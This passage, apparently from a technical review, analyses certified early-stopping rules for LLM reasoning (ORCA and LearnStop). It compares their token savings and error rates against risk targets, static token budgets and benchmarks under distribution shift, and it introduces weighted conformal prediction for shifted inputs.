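On CommonsenseQA, the max-threshold sets contain almost four of the five options, and their coverage is about 97%, well above the operator's target. How much the sets grow depends on the settings. At temperature 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average set grows only from 7.1 to 7.5 options, because the matched threshold is already close to the largest.

The same idea would work for stopping rules and groups of problems. An operator could certify one threshold for easy problems and one for hard problems, each with a failure probability of ε/2, and use the higher one for every problem. With ORCA's cumulative labels, a higher threshold can never cause more errors, so the risk would be below δ in both groups, and in any mixture of them, with probability at least 1 − ε. But in the example, the rule fails on 40% of the hard problems at its original threshold. With δ =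 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 500 hard problems among the 5,000 used for calibration, a threshold passes the test for the hard group only if it makes at most 36 errors (7.2%). The hard group would require a much higher threshold, which would make the model reason longer than necessary on the easy problems.

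## Results on problems like those used for calibration

Zhou and colleagues tested ORCA on 5,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, from three public collections. They took all 1,000 problems from s1K, which Wu and colleagues had used, and 2,000 each from OpenR1 and DeepMath. They used 3,000 problems to train the probes, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The calibration and test problems therefore come from the same sources, the situation the guarantee is meant for.

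DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, generated all the traces. A second model (Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B or Llama-3.3-70B) processed them, and the probe took that model's hidden states as input. Each of these three models had its own probes.

Zhou and colleagues recorded the full traces and calculated where each rule would have stopped. This is a fair way to count steps, because the probe does not affect the text before the stop. Dong and colleagues checked a similar calculation for their own stopping rule by also running the rule live on Qwen3-8B. The live traces differed from the recorded ones, so the rule stopped at the predicted point in only 53–58% of requests. But the share of questions it stopped early was within five percentage points of the prediction, and the mean response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens.

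The savings calculation leaves out the computation needed to process the reasoning trace. ORCA's best-known figure, savings of 47.5% with Qwen2.5-32B, counts steps that DeepSeek-R1 generated. Anyone who copied this arrangement would also have to run Qwen2.5-32B over the trace, though this is much faster than generating it. The extra pass is unnecessary only when the hidden states come from the model that generated the trace.

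### How savings and errors are counted

Zhou and colleagues define savings as 1 minus the ratio of the average stopping step to the average length of the full trace. Elsewhere they describe the same 47.5% as the mean of the savings on individual problems, which is usually a different number. Suppose the rule stops one trace at step 10 of 20 and lets another run for all its 80 steps. The savings are 10% by the first definition, since the rule avoided 10 of 100 steps, and 25% by the second, which averages 50% and 0%. An operator's bill depends on the first, but it is unclear which definition produced the published figures. Counting tokens instead of steps gives similar savings, 47.1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

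Let f be the first step at which the trace has reached the correct answer, and let τ be the step at which the rule stops. The rule makes an error if τ < f. The error rate with supervised labels is the share of problems with an error, counting only those for which f exists.

The plot of individual savings covers 902 of the 1,000 test problems, presumably because the other 98 were left out as problems that the trace never solves. In use, such problems can't be left out because nobody knows in advance which they are, and they affect the overall savings. Suppose a tenth of the problems are unsolvable for the model, their traces are twice as long as the others, and the probe never becomes confident enough to stop them. Saving 47.5% of steps on the solvable problems would then save 39% of all steps. If the probe stopped the unsolvable traces early, the overall savings could instead be higher than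 the published figure.

Because the labels are cumulative, a stop after step f counts as a success even if the model has abandoned the correct answer by then. Dong and colleagues asked four models for provisional answers at up to 14 points in each trace on MATH-500. On 8.6% to 12.6% of the questions, depending on the model, a correct answer was followed by a wrong one, though in most of these cases the model later recovered. Such a case would become a hidden error only if the rule stopped while the wrong answer stood. But if DeepSeek-R1's traces are similar, the share of wrong answers users receive would be somewhat higher than ORCA's error rate.

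### Savings at four risk targets

The table shows the savings for Qwen2.5-32B, with the error rate on the test problems in brackets. The plain probe and the probe with projections are the two versions of ORCA. The static probe is the method of Wu and colleagues, trained on the same 3,000 problems.

| Labels | Probe | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Static | 22.0% (5.5%) | 38.0% (10.5%) | 51.2% (15.9%) | 62.5% (20.8%) |
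| Supervised | Plain | 28.2% (5.3%) | 47.5% (11.0%) | 57.5% (15.2%) | 67.3% (19.2%) |
| Supervised | With projections | 23.3% (4.6%) | 41.4% (10.3%) | 56.0% (15.0%) | 67.4% (20.4%) |
| Consistency | Static | 16.6% (4.9%) | 34.5% (9.8%) | 48.3% (15.6%) | 57.3% (19.7%) |
| Consistency | Plain | 22.0% (4.5%) | 40.7% (9.6%) | 52.9% (14.1%) | 64.4% (19.3%) |
| Consistency | With projections | 23.2% (6.4%) | 39.7% (11.3%) | 52.4% (15.0%) | 62.9% (18.7%) |

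Both versions of ORCA saved more than the static probe in every column. ORCA's plain probe led by 4.6 to 9.5 percentage points, but at δ = 0.1 with supervised labels it also made slightly more errors than the static probe. Interpolating between the static probe's results at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.15 suggests that the static probe would save about 39% at the same 11.0% error rate, so the lead at equal error is closer to 8 points.

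Zhou and colleagues describe the rise from 38.0% to 47.5% as a relative improvement of 24.9%. Comparing the steps that remain is more useful to an operator. The static probe leaves 62.0% of the steps and the plain ORCA probe leaves 52.5%, so switching to the plain ORCA probe would reduce the number of steps by about 15%.

Consistency labels gave lower savings than supervised labels. The plain probe saved 40.7% at δ = 0.1 when trained and calibrated on consistency labels. This is more than the static probe saved with supervised labels, but the two figures are based on different definitions of an error.

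Savings varied widely between problems, with many traces running almost to the end and many others stopping almost at once. The median saving was 44.4% for the plain probe and 31.3% for the static one, so a few extreme cases do not explain the difference between the probes. Chance in the choice of test problems does not explain it either. Because savings on each problem lie between 0 and 100%, the standard error of the difference on 902 problems is at most about 2.3 points, unless one probe tends to save more where the other saves less.

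The other two reading models gave similar results. The next table shows savings at δ = 0.1 with supervised labels, again with error rates in brackets.

| Reading model | Static probe | Plain probe | Probe with projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.0% (10.5%) | 47.5% (11.0%) | 41.4% (10.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 29.5% (9.4%) | 39.4% (8.1%) | 37.6% (7.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.4% (10.4%) | 42.4% (9.0%) | 37.8% (8.1%) |

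The results for QwQ and Llama are better evidence for ORCA than the Qwen2.5 result that Zhou and colleagues put first, because with these two models the plain probe saved 7 to 10 points more than the static probe and made fewer errors. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in all three cases, so the results show that ORCA works with hidden states from different models processing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but leave it untested on reasoning written by other models.

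### Error rates against the target

With Qwen2.5-32B, 12 of the 24 error rates in the first table are above the risk target. The excess is small, at most 1.4 points, but fewer than half of the results should be above the target, because Learn-then-Test certifies a threshold only if the calibration error is well below it. With 1,000 calibration problems and ε = 0.05, the limits on the calibration error are as follows.

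| Risk target | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest calibration error that passes | 3.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 17.8% |
| Test errors, six probes with Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5–6.4% | 9.6–11.3% | 14.1–15.9% | 18.7–20.8% |

If the exclusion also removes about a tenth of the calibration problems, the limit at the 10% target falls slightly, to about 8.2%. All 24 test errors are above the highest calibration error the threshold could have had. The 24 results are not independent, because the probes share problems and an unlucky test set would affect them all.

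Chance could explain the result for a single probe. If the true risk were exactly 10%, a test on 902 problems would give an error rate of at least 11.2% about one time in eight. But the threshold first had to pass calibration, with 84 errors on 1,000 problems. If the risk were the same on both sets, the gap between that rate and the 101 errors on 902 test problems would be about two standard errors, and a gap at least that large in this direction would arise about once in 50 draws. The guarantee also allows the true risk to exceed the target for up to 5% of calibration sets.

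Zhou and colleagues repeated the full procedure with ten random seeds, each with a newly trained plain probe and its own calibration run. The mean error was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The seeds probably shared one split of the data, because ten different test sets of about 900 problems would have given a standard deviation of roughly one point from sampling alone. If so, the results are weaker evidence that the true risk is above 10% than they appear to be. The small spread shows that training the probe is stable, but measuring how often certification succeeds would require many new splits into calibration and test problems.

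Results with smaller calibration sets are also inconclusive. The test error was 2.4% with 50 calibration problems, 9.1% with 100 and 8.2% with 200, against calibration limits of 2%, 4% and 6%. Small calibration sets are noisy, so each of these gaps could be due to chance.

The published results don't establish the cause, but several are possible. The test problems may happen to be harder than the calibration problems. The results for QwQ and Llama count against this to some extent, because ORCA's error rates with them were between 7.6% and 9.0%, about what one would expect with a limit of 8.4%. The labels may also differ, because Qwen3-32B judged whether the answers at each step were correct, while GPT-4.1 did the grading for the evaluation. Setting the threshold with one grader's labels and measuring the error with a stricter grader's would raise the test error. The data split could also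 be responsible. Wu and colleagues divided s1K in the order of the dataset, and Zhou and colleagues give only the proportions of their split. If Zhou and colleagues also kept the original order, and the problems change along it, the calibration and test problems would not be exchangeable.

In Zhou and colleagues' main results, seven of the nine supervised error rates for targets from 5% to 15% are above the target. This conflicts with their statement that all the probes are slightly conservative in that range.

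Dong and colleagues used the same binomial test but repeated the split into calibration and test questions 50 times. At a risk target of 5%, the mean test risk was at most 3.6% for their learned stopping rule and 3.4% for a static token budget. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with about 660 calibration questions per split, the highest calibration error that passes the binomial test is 3.5%. As expected, the mean test risk there was close to this limit, between 3.2% and 3.6% for the two Qwen3 models. Across all their rules, settings and splits, the test risk exceeded the target in 3.6% of cases.

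### The static token budget as a baseline

Zhou and colleagues measure token savings against full reasoning, a common practice that Dong and colleagues object to. A static token budget also saves tokens, so a learned rule should have to beat it at the same risk target. Wu and colleagues compared their probes with static budgets, but they tried a few fixed lengths without certifying them.

Dong and colleagues certify both methods. For the static budget, they list possible lengths from long to short, in steps of 128 tokens up to 1,024 and 256 above that. They apply Learn-then-Test to this list, with the share of lost questions as the risk. The method needs no training data.

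LearnStop, a learned stopping rule, requests a provisional answer at up to 14 points in the trace. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that stopping now would lose nothing, using eight features that include the model's confidence in the answer, how often the answer has changed, the number of tokens used and the frequency of words such as "wait". The measured compute includes the tokens in the provisional answers.

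The experiments cover 15 combinations of model and task. The models are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The tasks are GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems. For each combination, the group randomly split the questions 50 times into a calibration half and a test half, with separate questions for training. The table shows mean savings at δ = 0.05 for eight combinations. The last column gives the range containing the middle 95% of the splits.

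| Task and model | Static budget | LearnStop | Difference in points | Range over splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 45.7% | +11.7 | +2.7 to +18.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | +17.0 | +9.1 to +25.1 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | +11.5 | +0.8 to +22.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 28.7% | +10.4 | +0.3 to +19.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% | −5.2 | −14.6 to +3.8 |
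| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | −14.3 | −23.4 to −5.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen-7B | 24.2% | 19.8% | −4.4 | −11.0 to +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | −6.3 | −12.5 to −1.0 |

LearnStop clearly beat the static budget for the Qwen3 models on mathematics with free-form answers, but on average it did worse than the static budget on MMLU-Pro with all four models. In the other seven combinations of model and task, it did better on AQuA and GPQA Diamond and worse on mathematics with the two DeepSeek-R1 derivatives. Averaged over all 15 combinations, LearnStop saved 22.7% and the static budget saved 20.5%. Compared only with full reasoning, LearnStop would have looked useful in all but one combination.

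With 250 calibration questions from MATH-500, the lead with Qwen3-32B could range from almost zero to nearly 20 points, depending on the split. ORCA's calibration set is four times as large, which should reduce this variation, but the published figures don't show by how much.

A static budget does well on MMLU-Pro in large part because the model gets many of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these questions cannot lower accuracy, and a static budget shortens the reasoning on every one that runs past the limit. They make up 18–41% of the questions there, compared with 3–8% in the Qwen3 mathematics settings. LearnStop gains less from them because its signals don't clearly indicate when to stop. ORCA's evaluation with supervised labels leaves out problems whose trace never reaches a correct answer, so a comparison on its test set would remove much of the static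 budget's advantage.

Which method is better also depends on the risk target: in 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once between δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.1, the target for ORCA's main results, the static budget alone saved between 34% and 50% in the four Qwen3 mathematics settings. These figures are not directly comparable with ORCA's 47.5%, since the models, problems and definitions of an error all differ, but they show that savings of that size are not in themselves evidence that a rule has learned when an answer is ready.

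Cost can also change how the methods rank. LearnStop's repeated requests for provisional answers take little compute if the server keeps the earlier text in memory, but if an outside provider charges for resending that text, they can cost more than they save. When each resent token was priced at a quarter of an output token, LearnStop with 14 requests saved nothing in any of the four Qwen3 settings on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro or MATH-500 that the group worked through in detail, while the static budget still saved tokens.

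ORCA would avoid most of this cost, because a probe on hidden states needs no provisional answers before it stops.

Dong and colleagues also tested a simple probe of that kind on Qwen3-8B. It takes the hidden state of a single token at each of the 14 points, reduces it to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression with fixed weights. At δ = 0.05, the probe saved 14.1% on MATH-500 and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 13.7% and 31.1% for the static budget. The range over splits included zero in both comparisons, so the probe had no stable advantage.

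They did not test ORCA, and their probe is a weak substitute for it. The probe was trained on 500 questions instead of 3,000, used one token instead of the average over a step, and did not change during the trace. Its cross-validated AUROC on the training questions was only 0.69 for MATH-500 and 0.73 for MMLU-Pro. A method that makes better use of hidden states might well beat the static budget, as LearnStop did on mathematics.

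Zhou and colleagues could compare ORCA with a static budget without generating new traces. Under their definition, the error rate of a static budget of B steps is the share of problems on which the correct answer first appears after step B. The shortest budget that passes at δ = 0.1 is therefore roughly the step by which 91.6% of the calibration traces have reached the correct answer. If this is step 40, and half of the traces have 30 steps and half have 70, cutting every trace at step 40 would save 30% of all steps. ORCA's advantage over the static budget would then be 17.5 points, instead of the 47.5 points measured against full reasoning.

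## Results on benchmarks outside the calibration data

Zhou and colleagues also tested ORCA under distribution shift, on five benchmarks not used for training or calibration. They used the same probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B and kept the thresholds that had passed calibration at δ = 0.1. The benchmarks are MATH-500, the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 30 problems each. The certificate does not cover any of them. The table shows savings, with error rates in brackets.

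| Labels | Probe | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Static | 24.8% (0.8%) | 64.3% (27.0%) | 15.8% (5.0%) | 13.9% (0.0%) | 14.7% (5.0%) |
| Supervised | Plain | 63.7% (2.3%) | 71.5% (30.0%) | 29.3% (15.0%) | 26.5% (5.6%) | 19.8% (5.0%) |
| Supervised | With projections | 67.0% (2.1%) | 66.5% (21.0%) | 29.5% (10.0%) | 25.8% (0.0%) | 13.4% (5.0%) |
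| Consistency | Static | 23.9% (0.4%) | 60.2% (32.8%) | 11.8% (3.3%) | 10.1% (0.0%) | 14.7% (10.0%) |
| Consistency | Plain | 55.5% (1.2%) | 59.8% (31.8%) | 14.1% (3.3%) | 16.6% (6.7%) | 15.4% (6.7%) |
| Consistency | With projections | 63.7% (1.6%) | 65.3% (32.8%) | 18.5% (3.3%) | 13.9% (0.0%) | 9.2% (0.0%) |

On MATH-500 with supervised labels, savings rose from 24.8% with the static probe to 63.7% and 67.0% with the two versions of ORCA, while error rates stayed near 2%. Zhou and colleagues include this result in their abstract. On GPQA Diamond, every probe's error rate was two to three times the target. In discussing the table, Zhou and colleagues mention the plain probe's 71.5% savings on this benchmark but not its 30% error rate.

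### Comparing probes at equal error

All these rules had the same 10% risk target, but their error rates differed widely. On MATH-500 the static probe erred on 0.8% of the problems, while the ORCA probes erred on 2.1% and 2.3%. Part of ORCA's gain therefore comes from erring more often, within the allowed limit.

To measure the rest, one would lower the static probe's threshold until it also erred on 2.1% of the problems, then compare savings. Zhou and colleagues publish only one point per probe and label type on MATH-500, so the static probe's savings at that error rate can only be roughly bounded. They would be at least 24.8%, because lowering the threshold cannot reduce them. The upper limit assumes that savings grow at most in proportion to errors, as they did on the familiar problems, where the static probe saved 4.0 points per point of error at the strictest target and 3.0 at the loosest.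 At 2.6 times its error rate, the static probe would then save at most about 65%. ORCA's lead at equal error could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 42 points.

The bracket depends on a few problems. With consistency labels, where all 500 problems count, the static probe made two errors, the plain probe made six, and the probe with projections made eight.

Dong and colleagues compared LearnStop, their learned stopping rule, with a static token budget at equal error rates. They certified LearnStop at a series of risk targets from 1% to 25%, plotted its savings against its error rate on test questions, and read off the savings at the static budget's error rate. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop's savings were 14.6 points higher at the common 5% target, but its error rate was 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for the static budget. At equal error, the lead shrank to 3.7 points. With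 Qwen3-8B, LearnStop had the lower error rate at the 5% target, and its lead grew from 7.0 to 8.6 points at equal error.

An operator without labelled MATH-500 problems could not have tuned the static probe's threshold to them, so ORCA's higher savings there would be a real benefit. But the same tendency to stop earlier can cause more errors on other benchmarks. With supervised labels, the plain probe saved more than the static probe on all five benchmarks, and made more errors on four and the same number on the fifth. Lowering the static probe's threshold could produce the same pattern.

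The probe with projections provides better evidence for ORCA. With supervised labels on GPQA Diamond, it saved two percentage points more than the static probe, and its error rate was six points lower. On AIME 2025, it saved 12 points more, and neither probe made an error. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it saved 40.4% and the static probe saved 26.7%, both with an average error rate of 7.6%.

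### Small counts on AIME

Zhou and colleagues leave out problems that the full trace never solves. The supervised error rates on AIME 2024 are 5%, 15% and 10%, all multiples of one twentieth, which implies that 20 of the 30 problems were scored. By the same reasoning, 18 problems were scored for AIME 2025 and 20 for AIME 2026. The plain probe's 15% on AIME 2024 is therefore three errors, and the static probe's 5% is one.

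With three errors in 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true risk is 3.2% to 37.9%. A risk of 3.2% would produce three or more errors in only one sample in 40, and a risk of 37.9% would produce three or fewer equally rarely. The result is therefore compatible with a risk far below the 10% target and with one almost four times the target. A rule with a true risk of exactly 10% would make at least three errors in about a third of such samples. The static probe made one error, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 24.9%, so these counts cannot establish which probe is safer.

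Combining the three competitions narrows the uncertainty only a little. The plain probe made five errors on the 58 combined problems, or 8.6%, with an interval from 2.9% to 19.0%.

In all ten repeated runs by Zhou and colleagues, the plain probe's error rate was 15.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.0% on GPQA Diamond. The runs all used the same problems and traces, so they don't show what the error rate would be on another 20 competition problems.

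The savings on AIME are also uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the linear probe behind the projections with a two-layer network, savings on AIME 2026 rose from 13.4% to 32.5%, but on AIME 2024 they fell from 29.5% to 25.8%. They publish no benchmark error rates for this variant, so the increase on AIME 2026 could reflect better scores or merely earlier stopping.

*MathArena* (2025) reports that most leading models show significant contamination on AIME 2024, meaning that its problems had probably leaked into their training data. A model that has memorized an answer may write it down early, which would make early stopping look safer than it is on new problems. The 2025 and 2026 competitions avoid this problem because they took place after the release of DeepSeek-R1, which generated the traces.

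Leading models now score close to 100% on several of these benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra reaches 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and the best score in LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* is 99.2%. In Vals AI's *AIME*, which covers the 2024 and 2025 competitions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 98.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.0%. ORCA's results therefore describe a model that fails on many more of the problems than current models do, and they don't show how early a current model's trace could safely stop.

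### GPQA Diamond and the five-benchmark average

Chance can't explain the high error rates on GPQA Diamond. The three supervised rates, 27.0%, 30.0% and 21.0%, are arithmetically possible together only if 100 of the 198 questions were scored. If the true risk were 10%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of that size would contain 21 or more errors. The difference between the static probe's 27 errors and the 21 errors of the probe with projections is less certain. With consistency labels, both probes had an error rate of 32.8% on all 198 questions.

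The 30% excludes the 98 questions on which the traces never reach the right answer, so a user would get a wrong answer more often than that. The plain probe stops too early on 30 of the other 100 questions, which leaves at most 70 of the 198 answers right, or 35%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. Without early stopping, up to 100 answers could be right.

The probes stopped these traces after about a third of their steps, which is risky on questions where the model settles on its answer late. Dong and colleagues measured how late this happens in the two Qwen3 models. On one in ten of the GPQA Diamond questions they answer correctly with full reasoning, the models settle on the answer only after 5,835 to 7,524 tokens, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, the range is 2,048 to 3,072 tokens.

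ORCA's updates are supposed to help on benchmarks outside the calibration data. But on GPQA Diamond, with supervised labels, the plain probe made slightly more errors than the static probe. With consistency labels, it made about as many.

Zhou and colleagues also report error rates averaged over the five benchmarks. With supervised labels, the average is 11.6% for the plain probe and 7.6% for both the static probe and the probe with projections. The static probe's average is below the 10% target despite an error rate of 27.0% on GPQA Diamond, because its rates on the four mathematics benchmarks are between 0% and 5%.

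Each benchmark has the same weight in this average, whatever its size. The three AIME competitions, with 58 scored problems between them, make up 60% of it, and GPQA Diamond makes up 20%. One more error on AIME 2024 raises the average by a full point, the same as five more errors on GPQA Diamond or about 24 more on MATH-500. The average is the error rate for an operator who receives a fifth of its questions from each benchmark. An operator whose users ask only science questions would see the GPQA Diamond error rate instead.

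### Moving a certified rule to another task

ORCA's five benchmarks all test transfer from one calibration set. Dong and colleagues also varied the calibration task. They certified a static token budget and LearnStop at a 5% risk target on one task, then applied both unchanged to another task with the same model. They tested 44 ordered pairs of calibration and test tasks, using four models and up to five tasks.

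The table shows the share of questions lost with Qwen3-8B, first for the static budget and then for LearnStop. The tasks are in order of average trace length, from 1,459 tokens on GSM8K to 6,809 on GPQA Diamond. Where the calibration and test tasks are the same, the figures come from held-out questions.

| Calibrated on | GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
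| GSM8K | 3.2% / 3.6% | 7.9% / 17.8% | 13.0% / 15.2% | 22.6% / 21.6% | 26.3% / 27.4% |
| AQuA | 0.4% / 1.1% | 2.1% / 2.5% | 2.8% / 3.4% | 5.5% / 9.3% | 9.3% / 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5% / 1.5% | 2.8% / 1.6% | 3.1% / 3.1% | 6.0% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 5.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.1% / 0.7% | 1.2% / 1.7% | 2.5% / 2.9% | 4.0% / 4.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 1.8% | 0.2% / 1.8% | 0.6% / 5.8% | 1.8% / 1.1% |

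Almost all the failures are above the diagonal, where the rule moves from a task with shorter traces to one with longer traces. The budget certified on school arithmetic cut 70.9% of the tokens on MATH-500 and lost 22.6% of the questions. Over all four models, the static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the target in 18 of the 44 pairs. Of the 22 moves from shorter to longer traces, 17 failed for the static budget and 16 for LearnStop. In the opposite direction, only one failed for the static budget and two for LearnStop.

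The worst case was the move from GSM8K to MATH-500 with R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its average trace grew from 189 to 2,767 tokens. The static budget lost 50.8% of the questions, and LearnStop lost 45.0%.

Moving to a task with shorter traces is safe but saves less than calibrating on that task. In those pairs, the static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% when calibrated on the task in use. LearnStop saved 14.8%, compared with 28.0%.

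LearnStop uses signals from each question, such as the model's confidence in its provisional answer, but it was not consistently safer than stopping at a fixed length. Its mean risk over all pairs was 7.1%, compared with 8.6% for the fixed length, but that advantage comes from the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With one of them, R1-Llama-8B, the version certified on GSM8K never stopped early, so it could not add errors on any benchmark. With Qwen3-32B both methods had a mean risk of 8.1%, and with Qwen3-8B LearnStop was slightly worse. One possible reason is that two of its eight features measure how long the trace has run, and competition problems need longer traces than school arithmetic.

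ORCA's results partly fit this pattern. Its calibration set contains difficult problems, and on the easier MATH-500 the static probe was too cautious, making few errors but achieving only modest savings. The ORCA probes achieved much more of the possible savings, as LearnStop did when moved to shorter traces. In both studies, adapting to the individual trace helped a rule save more on easier problems but did not reliably protect it on harder ones.

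Moving from mathematics to science does not always fail as badly as it did for ORCA. The rules that Dong and colleagues certified on MATH-500 lost only 4.0% and 4.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions with Qwen3-8B. These percentages are out of all questions, and the model answers only about 61% correctly, so 4.2% is about 7% of the questions it can solve. That is still far below the 21% to 30% for ORCA's probes with supervised labels. The two studies use different models, stopping signals and risk targets, so comparing them does not show what caused the gap.

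### Recalibrating on the new task

Dong and colleagues then repeated the certification with questions from the new task, without changing LearnStop's classifier. The mean risk fell below the 5% target in all 44 pairs, to at most 3.4% for the static budget and 3.6% for LearnStop. The static budget saved 20.7% on average, the same as budgets calibrated on those tasks from the start.

A new threshold restored LearnStop's risk control but not all of its savings. In the 32 pairs with a Qwen3 model, LearnStop saved 23.1% with its old classifier and 28.2% after retraining on the new task, compared with 21.1% for the static budget. In the 12 pairs with the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it saved 8.2% with the old classifier and 14.3% after retraining, both below the static budget's 19.4%.

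Recalibration requires at least 59 labelled questions from the new task for a 5% target. The next table gives the savings with larger calibration sets, averaged over the 37 pairs with at least 200 labelled questions.

| Calibration questions | 100 | 200 | Half of the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static budget | 13.9% | 19.1% | 23.8% |
| LearnStop, old classifier | 14.5% | 17.9% | 21.3% |

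Zhou and colleagues did not recalibrate any probe on the five benchmarks. Recalibration would probably have helped the static probe a great deal on MATH-500, because with 200 labelled problems and δ = 0.1, the binomial test accepts an error rate of up to 6%, more than seven times the static probe's error rate there. An operator who can label 200 problems needs to know how ORCA compares with a recalibrated static probe, and the published 24.8% does not measure that. On GPQA Diamond, recalibration would raise the thresholds and reduce savings that currently depend on far too many errors.

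The operator must also notice when the questions have changed. Ordinary traffic doesn't reveal which questions the model would have answered correctly if it hadn't stopped early, because the model never finishes reasoning about them. Dong and colleagues recommend regular audits in which the model finishes its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

A small audit can reliably detect only large failures. Suppose the operator audits 50 questions and recalibrates if the rule has lost six or more. A rule with a true risk of 5% would trigger recalibration about 4% of the time. The budget calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 has a risk of 22.6% and would trigger it 98% of the time. LearnStop, calibrated on MMLU-Pro and applied to MATH-500, has a risk of 8.2% and would trigger it only 22% of the time. Dong and colleagues point out that a move between benchmarks is a larger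 change than most drift in production, so the failures that are hard to detect may be the more common ones.

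## Adjusting prediction sets with unlabelled inputs from the new setting

Recalibration needs questions with known answers, but ordinary use of a model provides only the questions. Several methods use these unlabelled inputs to adjust a threshold set on old data. Nearly all were designed for the prediction sets of split conformal prediction.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If hard questions are more common among the new users than in the calibration set, one can count the hard calibration questions more heavily. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea into weighted conformal prediction, which gives each input x a weight w(x) equal to its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one.

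In the earlier example, the share of hard problems rose from 10% to 50%, so hard problems get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and easy ones a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The rule's error rate is 5% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, so its weighted average error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, which is its actual risk on the new mix. The calculation uses the new share of hard problems but no answers from the new population.

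For prediction sets, the weights change the threshold. Split conformal prediction in effect gives the same mass, 1/(n + 1), to each of the n calibration scores and to the unknown score of the new case. The weighted version gives calibration case i the mass

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The remaining mass, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to infinity, because the new score is unknown and could be arbitrarily bad. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α.

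If the weights are exactly right, coverage is at least 1 − α under two conditions. First, the shift must be a covariate shift, in which the inputs may change but the relation between input and answer does not. Second, as *KMM-CP* (2026) restates, every kind of input in the new population must also be possible in the old one, so weighting competition mathematics problems can't make them represent graduate chemistry. The method also can't correct for changed model settings. If only the sampling temperature changes, the inputs are the same and every weight is 1, so coverage stays as low as Doula and Mühlhäuser found it.

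Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They built a shifted test set by drawing some inputs more often than others, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. At a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Intervals with the true weights covered 90.8% of shifted cases.

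In practice, the true weights are unknown, but a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate them without using any answers. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), and the constant can be ignored because it cancels in the formula. On the wing data, weights from each of two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage. One, a random forest, sometimes put p at exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

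Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier, because fewer cases effectively determine it. A common formula for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 900 easy and 100 hard calibration problems and the weights above, the effective sample size is 360 instead of 1,000. On the wing data, coverage varied more between splits under the shift with the true weights than it did without the shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

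The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that running the weighted method at a suitably stricter level gives a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets. The paper compares this with a weighted form of Learn-then-Test, the natural counterpart for stopping rules like ORCA's. In one of its examples, a rare group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and all others have a weight of about 0.99. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, with 48 cases instead of 1,000, although the effective sample size is still roughly 800.

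### Domain-shift-aware prediction for language models

Text has far more dimensions than the five variables of the wing data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls estimating such ratios in high dimensions ill-posed and notes that the estimation error voids the guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the weights from a compressed representation of each prompt. Its method, DS-CP, has five steps.

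1. Convert every old and new prompt into an embedding, a vector that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Train a classifier to tell the old embeddings from the new ones.
3. Convert its probability for each calibration prompt into a weight, p/(1 − p), corrected for the numbers of old and new prompts.
4. Add a fixed mass λ at infinity, in place of the new prompt's own weight.
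5. Take the score at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α as the threshold for all the new prompts.

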